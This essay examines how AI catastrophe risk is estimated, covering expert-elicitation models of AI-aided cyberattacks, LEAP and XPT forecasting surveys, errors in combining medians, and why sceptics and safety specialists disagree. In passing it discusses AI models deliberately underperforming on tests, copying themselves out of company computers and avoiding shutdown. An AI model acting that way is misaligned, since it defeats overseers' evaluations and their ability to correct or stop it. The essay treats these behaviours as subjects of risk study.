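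Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal gangs each attack hospitals four times a year. To succeed, a gang must get into the network (60%), avoid detection (50%) and lock the files (20%), so 6% of attempts succeed. If each success costs $5 million, the baseline (the expected yearly damage without AI) is 50 × 4 × 0.06 × $5 million, or $60 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of gangs to 60, their attempts to six a year and the three probabilities to 70%, 60% and 30%. The expected damage rises to about $227 million, nearly four times the baseline, although none of the inputs rose by more than half.

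To estimate AI's effect on each number, the modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate the probability that attackers using the model would complete a step. The answers form a curve that relates test results to probabilities. When a company releases a new AI model, the modellers can estimate its risk from the curve without assembling another panel.

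The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private first estimate. The group then discusses the estimates. In such exercises, people often discover that they have read the question differently. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the modellers combine only the second estimates. For every quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Superforecasters also join the discussion to question the specialists' reasoning.

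To estimate total damage, the modellers fit probability curves to each expert's answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves and calculates the damage, then repeats the process many times. Each run uses only one expert's values because her answers may depend on each other. For example, she may think there are many attackers because attacks are easy, and combining her estimate of the number of attackers with a colleague's estimate of how easy attacks are would describe a world that neither of them believes in. The runs together give a range of outcomes and their probabilities, which a regulator could use to find the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

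If an attacker can succeed by several separate routes, the modellers combine them with

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

This assumes that the routes are independent, so that failure on one doesn't make failure on another more likely.

This is far more informative than a concern rating because each question is about a specific event in a specific period, and an outsider who disagrees with the total can find the step that causes the disagreement. But it takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field, and the result covers only one scenario.

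Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed the trends and reasoning of one human group. In a separate comparison of expected harm, it gave lower estimates of how much attackers would gain from an AI model that had mastered a well-known hacking benchmark. The team also tested a human reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and making accurate estimates is harder than spotting false ones.

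### What the steps leave out

Murray and colleagues don't estimate AI's total risk, because experts could give credible estimates only for detailed scenarios, and that detail limited how much the model could cover. Models of this type often include a "leak" term for routes to disaster that nobody has listed, but the team sets it to zero for simplicity. The modelled risk of an unforeseen attack is therefore zero, as in Acemoglu's paper, even though the team's model is meant to measure harm. The team also doesn't claim that its method suits slow, spreading harms such as job market disruption.

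The method probably underestimates the largest losses, even for the attacks it includes. Experts describe their uncertainty about the average attack, which is hard to judge when a few attacks cause most of the damage. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert picturing a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

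The assumption of independence can also make the total too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 attackers who each have a 10% chance of success, or strong, with 50 attackers who each have a 50% chance. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 30 × 30%, or nine successful attacks. The correct average is 13, because attackers are most numerous when they are most likely to succeed. Similarly, if testers failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, its scores on every benchmark could be too low. Estimates based on those scores would then all be too low, and adding more experts would not correct them.

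*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes further doubts. Murray is a co-author, so some of the doubts come from people who build these models. The paper notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking that takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for AI-designed pandemics. A specialist's record on ordinary cyberattacks would help only if skill at judging common events carries over to unprecedented ones.

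Jackson and colleagues also doubt that methods from nuclear safety will transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that are hard to spot. Experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree about both which events would lead to disaster and how likely each one is. For example, one expert might think an AI takeover would begin with a system copying itself out of a company's computers, while another expects the company to hand over control willingly. Discussion may bring their estimates of the chance of an escape closer together, but the second expert doesn't think a takeover requires one, so the average of those estimates would not be the chance of a takeover as either expert understands it.

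A Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on others, can represent the dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues use a simplified one, and Jackson and colleagues consider such networks a good way to make causes explicit and to update a model with new evidence. But representing dependence more faithfully requires more probabilities from experts, who already find the simple ones hard to estimate. Fully describing a yes-or-no event that depends on three other such events takes eight probabilities, one for each combination of their outcomes. If it depends on ten, it takes 1,024.

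Although these problems are unresolved, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Much of the disagreement about AI's dangers is about how capable it will become. Forecasters can separate the two questions by asking for the risk under stated assumptions about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its LEAP panel survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability, under different scenarios for AI progress, that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow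 scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In Jones's spending model, the best level of government spending is 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 1% and zero at 0.1%, so the same panel's estimates could justify either. The comparison isn't exact, because LEAP's catastrophe might kill only one person in ten while Jones's kills everyone, and LEAP's first deadline is less than five years away.

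Rapid progress may not cause all the extra risk. A panellist might expect rapid progress only if governments decline to regulate AI, and the lack of regulation would then cause some of that risk. But the written explanations support a causal reading at least in part, because optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt.

The panellists disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. These panellists' forecasts already allowed for society's response, so lowering them to account for future regulation would be double counting. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

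The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Experts also gave a cybercrime forecast that an economic modeller could use directly. They expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress, or $70 billion under rapid progress.

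### Combining the scenarios

A policymaker who wants one number for the century has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. The institute's first LEAP report, in 2025, seems to contain the weights: 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the risk under moderate progress is *m*, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = 0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m

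If *m* is between 2% and 10%, the total is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The calculation is unreliable, even though this range looks like a sensible summary of expert opinion and includes the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The weights are predicted vote shares, not probabilities. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects the panel to disagree, might predict that 23% will choose rapid even though her own probability for rapid progress is zero. The predicted share would equal the probability only if the panellists were sure to be unanimous, because an expected 23% of the vote would then mean a 23% chance that they all choose rapid. The panel could also choose rapid as the closest match in a world that falls well short of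 the description used for the 10% estimate.

The 2025 report first presented these answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Critics objected, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, who later published a full account of the error. The institute corrected the wording, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Anyone who still uses the original version is putting a weight into the formula that the experts did not give.

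The calculation would still have been invalid with genuine probabilities, because medians can't be combined in this way. The following example has three imaginary panellists who consider only two scenarios.

| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ben | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Carla | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
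| Median | 20% | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The median of the panellists' own overall risk estimates is 2%, and the mean is about 6%. The 3.6% combines Carla's probability of rapid progress, Ben's estimate of the risk if it happens and Anna's estimate of the risk if it doesn't, so it doesn't represent any one panellist's view.

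The weights are also older than the risk estimates, and a panel that had seen another year of AI progress might have given the rapid scenario more weight. With weights of 50% for rapid, 10% for slow and 40% for moderate, the total would be between 6% and 9.2%. The total stays between 2% and 10% whatever the weights, so a reader who doesn't trust them is better off using the two conditional forecasts separately. The institute could get a proper total by asking each panellist for the probability of each scenario and combining the answers person by person.

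### Adding up separate risks

The probability that at least one of several risks causes a catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. On average, experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added AI-specific safeguards. Suppose each of the 18 has exactly a 10% chance. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is then about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they are independent, but 10% if either all of them do or none does.

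A shared cause would put the chance of at least one catastrophe in between. If there is a 20% chance that AI becomes powerful and poorly controlled, and each catastrophe then has an independent 50% chance of happening but none happens otherwise, each risk is still 10% likely. The chance of at least one is almost 20%. Experts could agree on all 18 separate figures and still hold any of these three views.

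Treating the risks as independent is especially hard to defend because the study's categories overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the two as independent risks would count the same attack twice. "Competitive dynamics" is mainly a reason companies might release unsafe systems, so much of its harm would come through other risks on the list.

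LEAP's question about smaller disasters provides a rough check. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 15%, though the earlier caution about combining medians applies here too. This is far below 85%, which might suggest that the Delphi risks are strongly dependent.

Dependence can't explain the whole gap. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, and the Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5%, so its total would exceed LEAP's 15% even under complete dependence. The definitions should make LEAP's figure the higher of the two, because LEAP counts an event that kills 50 people, while the Delphi study requires more than a million deaths. Both use a financial threshold of $100 billion.

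Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi study counts more than single events. Its catastrophes include severe damage to democracy, and its experts may have added up losses over several years. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians. Finally, the Delphi study asked its experts to assume that nobody would add safeguards, whereas LEAP's panellists could expect governments and companies to respond.

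The panels also differed. The Delphi study accepted volunteers with relevant experience, while LEAP recruits computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. The Delphi study collected its answers in late 2025, at least six months before LEAP's ninth wave. But AI advanced quickly in those months, which would more likely have raised LEAP's figures than lowered them.

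## Why safety specialists, AI researchers and superforecasters disagree on the probability

People who work on AI safety tend to give a much higher chance of disaster than AI researchers in general. AI researchers give a higher chance than superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The table compares the groups' medians. Its AI experts and superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

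| Group | Answers collected | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no time limit | 10% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 29 AI experts (XPT) | June to October 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
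| 88 superforecasters (XPT) | June to October 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts (XPT) | June to October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters (XPT) | June to October 2022 | The same | 2.13% |

The safety leaders' 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but the two groups answered different questions. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, which cuts the ratio to 25. The safety leaders' question also covered disempowerment. One safety leader put extinction alone below 10% and thought there was a significant chance that people would survive but permanently lose control.

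Selection matters at least as much. The safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and people who think the risk is tiny rarely work on reducing it. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the lowest was far above the typical superforecaster's. Their dates for AGI were early, with a median of 2033, but differences in those dates account for only about 6% of the variance in their risk estimates (correlation −0.25).

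The XPT gives a cleaner comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. The other experts studied biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields. Even so, the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction is close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in ESPAI a year later for a broader event.

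Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and reasons. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. According to one participant, superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, by which time the organisers no longer required anyone to post on the forum.

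Paying people for accuracy is difficult when nobody will know the answer until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning higher scores for closer predictions. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasons.

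Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about other people's views, but it can't reward someone for seeing a danger that everyone else has missed. In the XPT, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the median for all superforecasters. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which may fully explain their advantage.

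People who regularly make scored forecasts don't always give very low probabilities. Hadshar's comparison includes a 1.9% estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from the forecasting platform Metaculus. This is five times the superforecasters' figure, although the definitions may differ.

The groups were closer on how to divide resources. The institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AI was neglected in 2022, even though they considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

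### Why months of discussion changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One possible reason is that many experts had dropped out. A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Drop-out probably had little effect on the medians, since 29 of the 32 AI experts gave a forecast for extinction by 2100, but it would have left the superforecasters with fewer experts to argue with.

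Participants in the same discussion describe a format that made persuasion hard. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics then, as he recalled, waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another said that no conversation in a comment thread had ever changed his views, and he wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

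Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less charitable explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which is that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they had little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-term but not short-term forecasts, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

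The overestimate suggests that the worried participants misjudged their colleagues. The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because an unbiased person could produce it too. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than today's should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Motivated reasoning could just as easily have kept the superforecasters from raising their estimates as the experts from lowering theirs.

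Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a previously seen number, is also a poor explanation for the gap. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. This may have pulled the experts towards 5%, but the superforecasters had the same material, so anchoring should have brought the two groups closer together.

Different timelines are a more obvious explanation for the disagreement, and a survey after the tournament seems to test it. The institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate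 if they assume AGI.

That conclusion may rest on a change of wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later question was about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the median estimates for extinction from any cause were already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds, so the assumption of AGI may not have changed the estimates at all. Even if respondents were thinking only of AI, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so different timelines would explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

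### Twenty-two people and a search for cruxes

After the institute published the XPT results, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute had already run a study that tests this idea, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study.

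The 22 participants formed two equal groups. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

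Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants read, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

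| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The discussion contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median forecast rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

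The 80 hours spent on this one question count against Scott Alexander's explanation. In a survey at the end, each side could also list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out that group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

That omission may matter, because the sceptics' first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The choice between these two descriptions can produce most of the gap even if the groups disagree about nothing else. If extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If survival requires five successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23%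 risk of catastrophe. Each step in both lists sounds moderate, and the results are close to the two groups' medians. Someone who had to write out both lists and make them agree would find it harder to settle on either number.

The participants and organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. They collected about 250 ideas, turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

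One of the best near-term questions for explaining the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts, averaged over yes and no. For the median pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. In general, a single near-term question explained around 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Participants gave no forecasts for combinations of events, so we don't know how much several questions would explain together.

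A forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later, so a low estimate limits the chance she can give to a large increase. In one of the study's examples, a sceptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of an alarming event. If the event would raise her estimate to 3.37%, its absence must lower it to 0.41%, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. A sceptic at 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance of evidence that would raise her estimate to 20%, because a higher chance would already put her estimate above 0.12%.

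The 5% is therefore an expected value, and an actual result could close far more of the gap. If METR did find an AI that copied itself and resisted shutdown, some sceptics might change their forecasts a lot. They didn't expect this to happen, or expected that an AI that technically met the criteria would be fairly harmless.

The concerned group found questions about progress in making AI do what people intend most informative, while the sceptics found questions about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power most informative. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its abilities were not very informative to either side. So these participants did not expect rapid progress on tests, which has moved many timeline forecasts, to settle their disagreement about danger.

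Both sides expected to learn a lot from whether people in their own group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind would indicate that important new evidence had appeared. But it could also mean that people tend to adopt their friends' views. If so, the eleven concerned participants hold fewer than eleven independent opinions, and the sceptics' opinions are not fully independent either.

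### Different assumptions about how the world changes

Both groups expected AI to become powerful this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed on what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

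The two groups disagreed much less when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, a little over 2% would fall by 2100, almost 20 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Either they expected the danger to grow over the centuries or most of their 30% was for outcomes short of a permanent collapse.

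In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%), but for extinction by 2100 it was only eight times theirs. A superforecaster who expects change to come slowly can accept much of what a safety specialist says about advanced AI and still give a low probability of extinction this century.

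Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to starting assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden extinction of a widespread species unlikely. The concerned group started from the example of humans, a more intelligent species that spread across the continents while many large mammals died out. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

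Neither starting point is clearly right. The slow pace of most change is weak evidence about the rare technology that breaks the pattern. There are also few cases of a more intelligent species arriving, and none involved a species that people had built and could study. The absence of past human extinctions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would have been left to record one.

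Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether distrust of long arguments should favour the sceptics. One thought the sceptics' arguments were shorter because they can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He added that safety specialists have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

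The last point is a fair reason for caution about safety specialists' estimates, but it doesn't show that they are too high. Superforecasters have a reputation for calm judgement and might not want to be seen panicking. The argument about long chains of reasoning also applies to the claim that humanity will notice the danger, agree on a response and apply it in time, since that claim has several steps too.

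In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. This supports the idea that general outlook plays a part, because differences in knowledge of AI alone would not easily explain the pattern. But experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, so a general tendency towards pessimism can't fully explain the disagreement either.

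Rosenberg and colleagues list three more specific disagreements: how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The difficulty of killing everyone explains less of the gap between the groups than one might expect. When the institute asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, which leaves many survivors in remote places, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

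### Does knowing more about safety make people more worried?

Many AI researchers have never studied the arguments that worry safety specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety concepts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded.

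Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

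Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. If he is right, researchers who learn about safety concepts should become more worried. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if worry came first, because researchers who dismiss the subject have no reason to learn concepts such as instrumental convergence. The same problem applies to the ESPAI finding that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities.

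The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was also small, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The 15% who thought they could always turn AI off were about four people.

A handful of safety researchers could produce most of this correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and most came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field attended. On a five-point scale of agreement that risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else's, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.19 even with no relationship between familiarity and concern among the other 91%. The 1.5 figure is a guess, but a modest one for people who work on the subject. Field could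 check how much the safety researchers affect the correlation by recalculating it without them.

The survey included an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Respondents were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people were left at that point, or about 22 per text, and a text that takes less than five minutes to read teaches much less about AI safety than studying the field would.

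The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer learning about AI risk. They read a series of essays on it and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, but their views did not change. That counts against the idea that knowledge raises concern, though not decisively, because the organisers had picked people who had already heard some of the arguments in the XPT and rejected them. A researcher who has never heard the arguments might respond differently.

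Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning. A sceptic could conclude that their concern comes from ignorance of how AI works, which is about as justified as attributing scepticism to ignorance of AI safety. A better study would offer a full course on AI safety to randomly chosen researchers and, a year later, ask everyone, including those not offered the course, for probabilities.

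Field's respondents were less divided than these comparisons suggest. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the probability is about 1% and finds an estimate of 20% absurd could easily hold both views.

### Who has been more accurate

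The XPT also included short-range questions so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later compare participants' accuracy with their views on extinction. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

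Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
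| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. But the four results amount to roughly one surprise, because the same improvement in language models is behind all of them. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI don't reflect a general distrust of new technology. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters in the XPT, but in 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

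The experts were right about the speed of AI, which is some reason to take their timelines more seriously but much less reason to trust their estimates of the danger. Across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate in their views on extinction.

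There are two reasons not to expect a strong correlation, even if one side understands AI risk better. First, people who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the next few years, so the results could hardly show which side was more accurate. Second, many of the resolved questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule would also predict human survival every year, and it would be correct until extinction occurred.

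In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a smaller AI disaster by 2050 a somewhat higher probability than experts did. This suggests that their low estimates for extinction come more from doubts about how far a disaster would spread than from a belief that AI is safe. However, the superforecasters in that survey may be different people from those in the XPT, and four years had passed between the two.

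More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

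## Whether expert concern should count as evidence in a forecast

The argument for using expert concern in a forecast has three premises: AI researchers know things that bear on how dangerous AI will be, the worry they express reflects that knowledge, and the forecast does not already include it. If all three are true, the forecast should change.

The argument doesn't settle how far the forecast should move, or in which direction. In December 2024, AI researchers' median answer to AI Impacts' general question was a 10% chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A forecaster who had put that chance at 30%, and had assumed that most researchers would agree with her, should lower her estimate when she reads this. The argument also doesn't require researchers to be good forecasters, because estimates that are often somewhat wrong can still distinguish a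 large risk from a small one.

### What people who build AI can know

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with it. Granger Morgan makes this objection in general terms in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned climate scientists and energy specialists about uncertain quantities since the 1990s. He warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, and that their ability to predict is more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave.

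The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on both the technology and how people respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of becoming powerful enough to cause one, that developers then have a 20% chance of losing control of it, and that governments and companies then have a 4% chance of failing to contain the damage. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.4%. AI researchers have relevant knowledge about the first two numbers, and if they persuaded a forecaster that the chance of losing control was 20% rather than 10%, her estimate would double. But if she thinks the chance of failing to contain the damage could be between 1% and 50%, the overall risk could be between 0.1% and 5%, and expertise in machine learning would not narrow that range.

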